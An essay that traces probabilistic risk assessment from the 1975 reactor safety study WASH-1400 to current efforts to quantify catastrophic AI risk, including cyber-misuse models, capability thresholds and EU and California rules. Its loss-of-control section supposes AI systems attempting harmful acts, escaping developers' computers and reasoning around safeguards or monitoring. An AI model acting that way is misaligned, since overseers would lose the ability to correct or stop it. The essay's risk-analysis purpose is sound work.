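# What the dispute over nuclear accident probabilities teaches about estimating catastrophic AI risk

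## How a probability was put on a reactor accident

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will fail and how much harm its failures will do. An analyst lists the ways the system can fail, estimates how likely and how harmful each one is, and combines the results. The method took its modern form in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called by its document number, WASH-1400. WASH-1400 estimated the probability that the core of a US commercial reactor would melt, which had never happened in a reactor of the type studied.

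People have argued about that estimate ever since, and the argument is now relevant to AI developers and lawmakers. They are starting to want probabilities for catastrophes that AI might cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with an AI system's help. Those catastrophes have not happened either, so anyone estimating their probability has to do roughly what the reactor analysts did.

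A power reactor splits uranium atoms in its core to heat water. Operators can stop the splitting quickly, but the fragments left in the fuel are radioactive and go on giving off heat, at first a few percent of the heat produced at full power. Something has to carry that heat away, so plants have spare cooling systems, plus emergency ones in case a pipe breaks and the normal cooling water escapes. If all of them fail, the fuel melts. WASH-1400 concluded that large amounts of radioactivity could get out in no other way, which is why the core gets so much attention.

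### What counts as risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, supplied the definition that US nuclear regulators now use. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each thing that can go wrong gets a row in a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole table:

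R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Sorting the rows by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst row, produces a curve. For any number of deaths, the curve gives the chance of an accident at least that bad.

Kaplan and Garrick argued against a common shortcut, which defines risk as probability times consequence. Rasmussen's team had used it in an early chapter of WASH-1400. The United States had 15 million car accidents in 1971, with one death per 300 accidents, so the team calculated a risk of 50,000 deaths a year. The shortcut loses little information for car accidents. But an accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years have the same product, and hardly anybody would call them the same risk. The curve distinguishes them, and the team later printed such curves for reactors.

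The two authors also distinguished frequency from probability, words that most people use interchangeably. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, which one could in principle count, and "probability" for a degree of belief. Nobody in 1975 could count core melts, so a figure like "one in 20,000 per reactor per year" expressed what a group of engineers believed about a frequency, given what they knew. Much of the later argument is about how much they knew.

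### "Credible" accidents

Early regulators relied on judgment to assess how likely an accident was. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a designer listed "credible" accidents and gave the plant safety features that could cope with each. Loss of the outside electricity supply was credible. A meteor strike was considered possible but not credible, so nobody had to design for it. The procedure didn't require failure rates, which hardly anyone had in the 1950s.

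The other early safeguard was distance. A committee of government advisers under the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people out of a circle around each reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. That gave five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, where some of the circles extended beyond the site. The committee wanted better reassurance. Wellock (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, reports in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the committee noted in 1950 that proof of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would settle its worries.

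General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to supply the proof. In 1953 its statistics director proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, studying each one separately, and then combining the results. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) used the same basic idea two decades later. Within eight months, the company had concluded that it could not get realistic numbers this way. According to Bartel, the staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew the other's field.

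In 1957 Congress was preparing a law to indemnify the public against nuclear accidents and wanted to know how bad one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory studied the question for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740) dealt with the worst possible accidents at a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. If the coolant suddenly escaped and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Wellock reports that the Commission polled experts on the probability, though some refused to give a figure, and settled on a value in the range of one in a million per reactor-year. The Commission added that nobody would ever know the exact value.

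Readers got a definite death toll alongside a probability that the publisher itself called unknowable. Unsurprisingly, they remembered the death toll. Time magazine later judged that the example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument.

Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update in 1964. The worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, although one committee member had expected newer safety systems to improve the results. The Commission tried to put this figure in context with probabilities. According to Wellock, one contractor used a limited operating record to estimate one major accident every 500 reactor-years, or two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate combined judgment with failure data and ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion per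 reactor-year. Even at their closest, the two estimates differ by a factor of 200,000. The regulatory staff called them useless, and the Commission left the update unpublished.

Until 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission could claim that a reactor's containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public, would hold in every case. That year experts reviewing two large new reactors recognized that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment building. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that after 1966 the nuclear community had to admit that a severe accident was possible and argue that it was very improbable. The community had no accepted way to show that such an accident was very improbable.

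Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update, and the new Environmental Protection Agency asked why environmental impact statements could ignore the worst accidents. Under this pressure, the Atomic Energy Commission promised Gravel a new study. In March 1972 its technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan it. Hanauer had earlier told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities" when it put the odds of one type of accident at less than one in 400 trillion. He wondered about the new study, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

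### Event trees and fault trees

Methods of diagramming failures had improved since 1953, as had computers and the supply of data. Bell Labs had devised fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile program. Rasmussen's team first planned to use only fault trees, but found them poorly suited to the way a reactor's safety systems depend on one another. The team therefore added event trees, which it adapted from the decision trees used in business schools. Wellock regards combining the two as the study's key innovation.

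An event tree runs forward in time from one triggering event, such as a large break in a cooling-water pipe. The analyst lists, in order, the systems that ought to respond: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. At each system the tree splits into one branch where the system works and one where it fails, so four systems give 16 paths. The analyst then strikes out the many paths that make no sense, since nothing downstream can run without electric power. In the simplified example in WASH-1400, this removes about half of the paths.

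Every remaining path is an accident sequence with a definite ending, such as a melted core inside an intact building. To get its frequency, analysts multiply the frequency of the trigger by the probability of each failure along the way. Strictly, they should also multiply by the probability of each success, but safety systems nearly always work, so analysts usually treat that probability as one.

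The event tree needs a failure probability for each system, but whole systems fail too rarely for anyone to have counted. A fault tree therefore works backward from a system's failure to its causes. Rasmussen's team used the example of losing electric power to the safety systems, which need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls. Losing either current counts as losing power, so the two failures meet at an OR gate, where small probabilities add, and two probabilities of 0.001 make 0.002. One level down, the alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's own diesel generators. Both sources have to fail for the current to be lost, so their failures meet at an AND gate, where probabilities multiply. The analyst keeps going down until the causes are ordinary failures, such as a stuck valve, that have happened often enough somewhere for records to exist.

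A simplified plant with invented numbers shows how the parts of the calculation combine. Small leaks occur once in 1,000 reactor-years. Either of two identical pumps can replace the lost water, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. The core melts only if a leak occurs and neither pump starts.

- Pump A fails AND pump B fails: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- A leak occurs, then both pumps fail: 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001 per reactor-year

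The core-melt frequency is one in 10 million reactor-years. If an operator also has to open a valve by hand and forgets once in 200 times, the forgotten valve joins the pumps through an OR gate. The chance of losing the water supply then rises from 0.0001 to 0.0051, and the core-melt frequency rises about fiftyfold, to roughly one in 200,000 reactor-years. Adding a third pump would barely lower that frequency, because the forgotten valve accounts for nearly all of the risk.

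Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that pump B is no more likely to fail when pump A already has. If one botched repair can disable both, the chance of losing both may be closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000. Rasmussen's team named such shared causes as the most uncertain part of its work.

A real sequence from WASH-1400 has the same structure. A plant loses outside power about 0.2 times a year. The backup system that feeds water to carry off the heat then fails with probability 0.00015, and with probability 0.2 outside power does not return within about an hour, in time to prevent a core melt. The product is 0.000006, or six core melts per million reactor-years. The team knew that the backup system depended partly on outside power, because some of its pumps are electric. It therefore used a failure probability of 0.00015 instead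 of the 0.00004 that applies when outside power is available.

### The study and its answer

The Atomic Energy Commission commissioned the study, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over as sponsor in January 1975, after Congress broke up the older agency. Rasmussen directed the study as a part-time consultant, and Saul Levine, an Atomic Energy Commission official, ran it from day to day. About 60 people worked on it for three years, starting in the summer of 1972, and it cost about $4 million. They came from the Atomic Energy Commission, national laboratories, universities and companies such as Boeing, and most of them worked at the Commission's headquarters.

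The team analyzed two plants in detail. Surry Unit 1, in Virginia, is a pressurized water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid. Peach Bottom Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, is a boiling water reactor, which lets the water turn to steam in the reactor vessel. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start up. The analysts extrapolated from these two plants to the 100 reactors they expected the country to have by about 1980. They argued that newer designs would be safer, so the extrapolation would, if anything, overstate the risk.

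US commercial reactors had accumulated about 200 reactor-years of operation, too few to estimate how often most parts fail. The analysts therefore used failure rates from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants, where similar pumps and valves do similar work, and raised the rates for parts that would have to survive radiation and hot steam. They checked these figures against reports of nuclear incidents, mainly from 1972 and 1973. They found little data on human error and relied partly on judgment.

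The calculation used a range for each failure rate, with the top usually 10 or 100 times the bottom. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to see how much the result for a whole system varied, a method called Monte Carlo. Rasmussen's team defended the imprecise inputs by saying that a risk estimate can be wrong by a factor of 10 or more and still be useful. That seems fair if the question is whether cores melt once in a thousand reactor-years or once in a million. The defense is weaker against errors that all push the result in the same direction, which random draws from the ranges cannot reveal.

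The headline result of WASH-1400 was a core-melt frequency of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is the rounded average of the figures for two plants, Surry (6 × 10⁻⁵) and Peach Bottom (3 × 10⁻⁵). At that rate, 100 reactors would have a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The main report gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 1 in 3,300, or six times the central figure. The executive summary gives the probabilities in its accident curves an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

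The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000, which was higher than the Atomic Energy Commission had hoped. People in the industry had often quoted one in a million. Wellock notes that Rasmussen himself had given the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a melt with serious health effects in May 1973, before he had done much fault-tree work. Whatever else one thinks of the study, it was not simply made to produce the answer its sponsor wanted.

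The study's estimates of the consequences were more reassuring. The analysts sorted the possible releases of radioactivity into a handful of categories for each type of reactor, then combined these with weather records and census data to produce about 140,000 combinations. They concluded that most core melts would kill nobody in the short term, because the containment building would trap much of the radioactivity or the molten core would sink into the ground beneath it. An accident with 1,000 or more early deaths had a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. The worst case they reported was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about 1 in a billion per reactor-year and later cancers counted separately. That toll is almost the same as the 3,400 in WASH-740, but the new study attached a probability to it.

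For engineers the more useful result was the list of causes. Reactor safety rules had centered on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures for Surry gave that accident a minor role:

| Size of break in the cooling system | Estimated frequency per reactor-year | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 |
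| ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |

The smallest breaks account for about a third of Surry's total of 60 core melts per million reactor-years. Their share is this large because small breaks are ten times as common as large ones, and the pumps that deal with them are not much more reliable than the pumps for large breaks.

The analysis also identified human error as a weakness. After a large pipe break at Surry, operators had to realign the emergency cooling system when its first phase ended, and the estimated chance that the second phase would fail depended largely on the chance of operator error. Human error, together with testing and maintenance, was important in roughly half of the safety systems across the two plants. At Peach Bottom, the risk came mainly from ordinary shutdowns, about ten a year, when the reactor might fail to stop quickly or the cooling might fail to remove the remaining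 heat. Pipe breaks contributed very little to the risk there.

A ranking like this can be correct even if the totals are quite wrong. If every failure rate in the Surry tree were too low by the same factor, the total probability would be far too low, but small leaks would still rank above large ones.

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed an outside group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. According to Bartel's summary, the group's 1978 report endorsed the method but found that Rasmussen's team had understated its uncertainties and that the executive summary claimed too much.

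AI developers are now in roughly the position of reactor regulators before 1972. Leading companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they do when a model has them. Such a policy resembles the old list of credible accidents more than it resembles a PRA, because a company can write it and act on it without estimating how likely any harm is. Researchers who want that estimate cite WASH-1400 as a precedent. WASH-1400 had no record of the accident it studied, but it reached a number by breaking the accident into steps for which some evidence existed. The reactor analysts had one large advantage, because a reactor's parts are known and valves much like those at Surry had been failing at other plants for years.

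## How numbers are being put on catastrophic AI risk

WASH-1400 estimated the probability of a definite event, the melting of a reactor core. AI has no single equivalent event, so analysts must first decide what to quantify. Most companies measure how capable a model is at dangerous tasks. A few research groups also estimate how much harm that capability would lead to, for instance in dollars per year. Only an estimate of harm is a risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, because a capability score includes neither a likelihood nor a consequence.

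### What companies measure

Frontier safety frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a company adds safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds that companies had published for cyberattacks by January 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) had a "High" level for a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and a "Critical" level for one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) described a model that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) came closest to the language of risk. Its threshold was enough uplift (the increase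 in an attacker's chance of success, reach or speed that an AI system provides) to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a probability multiplied by a consequence, but the threshold didn't include a figure for either.

None of these thresholds contained a probability, though Magic, Meta and xAI put numbers on other quantities. Magic, a coding company, set a threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta referred to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. xAI defined a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Magic also described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but it gave no figure for that chance.

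Companies have a reason to set limits on capabilities rather than on harm, because they can test for a capability before they release a model. The rate of harm depends on what criminals, victims and defenders do, which the company doesn't control. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) described the lack of reliable risk estimates as the main problem with setting limits on risk directly.

Jackson and colleagues still found faults in the thresholds that go beyond the missing probabilities. Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave a company to decide for itself whether a model has crossed the line. The choice of comparison matters too, since many companies measure the danger of a new model against the AI systems that are already available. Suppose that each new model adds 20% to the expected harm and the company regards 20% as tolerable. After five releases the harm is about two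 and a half times what it was, and no single release has looked alarming. (The numbers are invented.)

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published attempts at estimating AI risk, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It concluded that most of them stopped at measuring capabilities. The paper treats a capability score as one input to a risk model. A company that measures only capabilities can report that a model passed a threshold and that the company added safeguards, but not how much risk the safeguards removed.

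### What the law asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must go beyond testing capabilities and carry out both risk modeling and risk estimation for "systemic" risks, which include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" risk modeling methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that specialists don't agree on what it covers.

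California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to specify thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to Jackson and colleagues' paper on cyber thresholds, crossing a threshold triggers duties to mitigate and disclose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes both SB 53 and the EU rules as largely leaving the method of assessment open.

Existing technical standards don't fill the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived. Two developers could therefore use quite different methods, get results that can't be compared, and both claim to have used the state of the art.

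### One attack with and without AI

The most detailed proposal for filling the gap comes from SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

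At its core, the method multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success causes. The following example uses entirely invented numbers for an imaginary type of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
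| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.25 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $90 million |

The success probability is the product of the probabilities of three steps. A group has to break into the network (0.2), spread through it (0.5) and lock the files (0.2), which gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02. If AI doubles the chance of breaking in and leaves the other two steps unchanged, the success probability rises to 0.04.

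Expected damage becomes four and a half times as large, although none of the four factors more than doubles. Someone who tested only whether the AI system helps with break-ins would have found the doubling and missed the other increases. AI might also draw in new criminals or let existing ones work faster, and a test of technical skill doesn't measure either effect.

Apart from the dollars, this is how WASH-1400 calculated the loss-of-power sequence, except that each "success" here is a success for the attacker.

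### From scenarios to a simulation

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios, each defined by its attacker, target and type of attack. Their example lists yield 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they keep those that are plausible, common in the historical record, and likely to change with AI. The nine scenarios in the cyber report range from an amateur tricking a firm into paying a false invoice to a leading state's hackers stealing secrets. Those in between involve data thieves, ransomware gangs and saboteurs of infrastructure.

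The second step breaks each scenario into parts that somebody can estimate. For the success probability, the analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. They leave out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. An attacker has to succeed at all of the remaining tactics, so these meet at an AND gate. Within a tactic there may be alternatives. If an attacker can try two independent ways in, with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*, the chance that at least one works is

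1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)

If two independent events have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the chance that at least one happens is 0.44. Adding the probabilities would give 0.5. That shortcut works for reactor parts because their failure rates are tiny. The analysts also use a "choice" gate for alternatives that rule each other out. For example, a thief might smuggle data out through a hidden network channel or through an insider with a USB stick, but trying one could expose the other.

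How finely to divide an attack is a matter of judgment. Small parts are easier to match to a specific test of an AI system. But an expert who estimates the overall chance that a state's hackers get into a network can allow for routes nobody has listed, while a model built from listed routes will miss some. Murray and colleagues stop dividing when they think choosing smaller parts would add more error than it removes.

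The third step sets a baseline, which is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. The numbers come from incident reports, police and government statistics, security companies and case studies, and an expert reviews each model. The data are patchy because attackers rarely publicize their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. To test the review process, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer read the model closely, but it is weaker evidence that the other nine probabilities are accurate, since the reviewer may have accepted them because they looked reasonable.

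In the fourth step, the analysts choose measurements of AI ability to feed into the model, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and pick five from each benchmark as markers of rising ability.

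In the fifth step, experts connect those markers to crime. They estimate the probability that a criminal group with full access to an AI system would get through a particular stage of an attack if a given task were the hardest one the system could reliably do. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss one another's answers and estimate again. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' probability estimates.

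The work is slow. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Covering ten factors at five levels of ability would have required 50 estimates per expert per round, but the team skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

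In the last step, the analysts turn every answer into a probability distribution and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, as Rasmussen's team did with failure rates. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use a curve whose mean is

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *a* and *b* are the ends of the range and *m* is the most likely value. Suppose that the most likely number of groups is 20, in a range from 10 to 90. The mean is (10 + 80 + 90) / 6 = 30, half as much again as the best guess, because the range stretches much further up than down. Each run of the simulation takes all of its values from one expert, so that a pessimist's views stay together instead of averaging out against an optimist's.

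The resulting distribution shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly damage. It doesn't show how much the damage varies from year to year, so it can't replace Kaplan and Garrick's curve of accident probabilities. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the total where rare, enormous losses make up much of the harm, which is a serious limitation for estimating catastrophic risk. They recommend modeling those losses separately.

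### What the cyberattack models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of autumn 2025 than without AI. Those systems could do 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. Modeling a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks raised the estimates further. Today's systems are well ahead of the 2025 ones, so the lower of the two modeled capability levels is already out of date.

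In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI raising the success rate or the damage per attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

The amateur email fraud showed the largest increase at the 2025 setting. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalized messages and gather information about targets. That seems plausible, but neither benchmark tests whether AI can manipulate people, so the largest increase in the report depends on what a language model inferred about fraud from scores on hacking exercises.

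The estimated damage fell in the two remaining scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large firms. This is partly because the simulated experts thought the AI tools of 2025 would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the estimates for reasons that have little to do with AI. In the example of the 20 criminal groups, narrowing the range to between 10 and 30 lowers the mean from 30 to 20, so the estimated damage falls by a third even though the best guess is unchanged.

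A ranking like the one in WASH-1400 can still be right if all its inputs are wrong by the same factor. But in the cyber report the narrowing affected some scenarios much more than others, so it could change the order of the estimates as well as their size. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but suggest that the results can help set priorities. The results may not be reliable enough even for that until somebody repeats the eight simulated scenarios with human experts.

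The human and simulated experts both estimated only one scenario, and comparing their answers gives some idea of the possible error. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded in the model, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large.

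The model raises its estimates by assuming that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, as if no safeguard worked, and that defenses don't improve. An analyst could relax the first assumption by multiplying the estimates by the probability that an attacker gets around the safeguards. Other choices lower the estimates, such as leaving out entirely new kinds of attack.

The weakest step in these estimates is the one from benchmark scores to crime. Rasmussen's team could use valve failure rates observed at other power stations, but according to the cyber report, no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in criminals' success. Controlled experiments, in which people attempt a task with and without AI, would supply better evidence for some steps, but they are expensive and nobody can run them on foreign intelligence services.

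Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), whose work the methodology paper describes, measured the cost of attacks instead, which avoids guessing at success rates. They started from more than 12,000 real incidents in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and asked experts which steps take at least 10% of an attack's resources. They then measured how much cheaper AI makes those steps. A risk estimate would still require working out how many attacks and victims the lower costs would lead to.

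Most of these scenarios are also a long way from catastrophe. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues cite conditional estimates by Righetti, and by Halstead and Righetti, both from 2025. These assume a finding, for example that AI raises the share of science undergraduates who can synthesize a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and estimate how much more likely a lone terrorist would then be to start an epidemic. Conditional estimates show what an experiment's result would mean before the experiment exists, but they aren't yet estimates of the risk from any actual model. The scarcity of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline.

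### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think that single probabilities promise too much where no accident record exists. Their framework, "PRA for AI", sorts both likelihood and severity into broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide. As the SaferAI methodology paper describes it, the framework has ten levels, with severity running from marginal to globally catastrophic. It also suggests a short formula for likelihood:

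P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Wisakanto and colleagues' method differs from SaferAI's mainly in how it searches for hazards. Assessors work through a classification of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from a shortlist of familiar attacks. For each entry, they consider harm from the system's competence and from its incompetence. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the system features that would make them possible. They then use a workbook to collect the bands, evidence and assumptions into a "risk report card".

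This is broader, but Murray and colleagues object that it can leave an assessor with an overwhelming number of scenarios. SaferAI's nine models are much more detailed but omit much more.

Bands also widen quickly when an analyst multiplies them. In an invented example, a capability exists with a probability between 0.1 and 1, and the other two factors in the formula each lie between 0.01 and 0.1. The product can be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. All three factors are unlikely to sit at the same end of their bands, so the realistic range is somewhat narrower. Still, an assessor who reports a final band only a factor of ten wide has added a judgment that the three inputs don't contain. Bands do show readers how rough the inputs are, whereas a figure such as 0.0004 tends to look like a measurement.

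### Estimates that change with the evidence

In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose estimating risk with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. When one node's state becomes known, the network recalculates the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to get a password or money. Their sketch connects factors such as an AI system's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

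A network with two nodes is enough to show the calculation. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked on links in AI-personalized messages, against 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose that half of all phishing messages are personalized, which is an invented figure. The overall click rate is then

0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.33

If cheaper AI raises the personalized share to 90%, the probability of a click rises to about 0.50. Investigators can also use the network to reason from an effect to its cause. If half of the messages are personalized and an investigator knows only that somebody clicked, the probability that the message was personalized is 0.27 / 0.33, or about 82%. A fault tree can produce the probability of a click, but the standard version has no procedure for revising its inputs after an incident.

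SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but of a restricted kind. An analyst can use them to calculate the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but not to work out how success at one stage should change the estimate for any other stage. Jackson and colleagues want a network that developers keep updating with test results, incident reports and expert opinion. It would give the probability that a risk has reached a state such as "high" or "intolerable".

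Jackson and colleagues have not built one that does this. The phishing network is an illustration, and the paper contains no estimate of the risk from any AI model. Much of its evidence is hard to interpret. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier, but the count doesn't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. They acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning the results of AI tests into probabilities.

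They recommend Bayesian networks partly because these can work with scarce data. This is true in the limited sense that a network can use an expert's guess where a count is missing and carry the uncertainty through correctly, but the Monte Carlo simulation that SaferAI uses can do the same. With either method, the first estimate depends heavily on the guess and improves only if relevant evidence arrives later.

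### Why loss of control mostly has no number

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's intentions and they can't correct or stop it. Murray and colleagues designed their method for this risk too, but have tested it at length only on cyberattacks. Their idea of uplift is hard to apply to loss of control. Ransomware existed before AI, so an analyst can take a known rate and estimate how much AI multiplies it. Without AI, the rate at which people lose control of AI systems is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero.

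An analyst could instead multiply the number of tasks an AI system performs by the probability that it attempts something harmful in a task, the probability that safeguards miss the attempt, and the damage that results. The company knows the number of tasks, but the probability of an attempt is much harder to estimate. If the company runs 10,000 tests and sees no attempts, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the system then performs 10 million tasks a day, that limit still allows up to about 3,000 attempts a day.

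Even this limit assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. Wisakanto and colleagues note that AI systems can change their behavior through learning and reasoning about their own situation. They compare analyzing such systems to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. A reactor's physical parts can fail in ways nobody foresaw, but they can't learn or reason their way around a safeguard. Engineers also can't yet divide a modern AI model into parts with separate failure rates, a step that WASH-1400 depended on.

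A quantified safety case comes closest to a calculation that needs neither attackers nor a baseline. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Murray and colleagues describe proposals to give each claim in the argument a probability and combine these into a level of confidence in the conclusion. For loss of control, the claims might be that a model lacks the ability to escape its developer's computers, or that monitoring would catch an attempt. The probabilities would come from test results where these exist and from the assessors' judgment elsewhere.

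High confidence is hard to reach this way. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the whole argument has only about a 90% chance of holding. Reaching 99.9% would require each claim to be about 99.99% certain, and tests of current AI systems rarely justify anything close to that. The 10% left over in the first example is the chance that at least one claim is false rather than the chance of catastrophe, since a system can be harmless even when the argument for its safety is wrong. Estimating the chance of catastrophe would require a model of what happens after a claim fails, and that model would need all the quantities that the safety case had avoided.

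## When safeguards fail together

Analysts multiply probabilities for backup pumps, the steps of a cyberattack and the claims in a safety case. This gives the right answer only if the events are independent. If one botched repair can disable both pumps, the product is far lower than the real chance that both fail.

A common-cause failure, often called a common-mode failure in older texts, is the failure of several components or safeguards from one shared cause. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, distinguished it from cascading failures and coincidences. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes others to fail, as when a burst pump floods the pump beside it. In a coincidence, unrelated faults occur together, as when a bearing wears out in one pump on the day a fuse blows in the other. Multiplying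 the components' individual failure probabilities works for coincidences, but it underestimates the probability of common-cause and cascading failures.

A single maintenance mistake can be repeated across several pumps. Someone who tests three pumps in a row and gets the procedure wrong on the first will probably get it wrong on the other two. A mistake on the third can't affect the two already back in service, so the number of pumps lost depends on where the error starts. Hardware faults have no such order. Samanta and Mitra listed several of these maintenance errors at the pressurized water reactor in WASH-1400. In one, an operator leaves the valves of the backup feedwater pumps shut after the monthly test. If a very small pipe break followed and nobody corrected the mistake, the core was certain to melt, however many pumps the plant had.

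### The 1965 estimate

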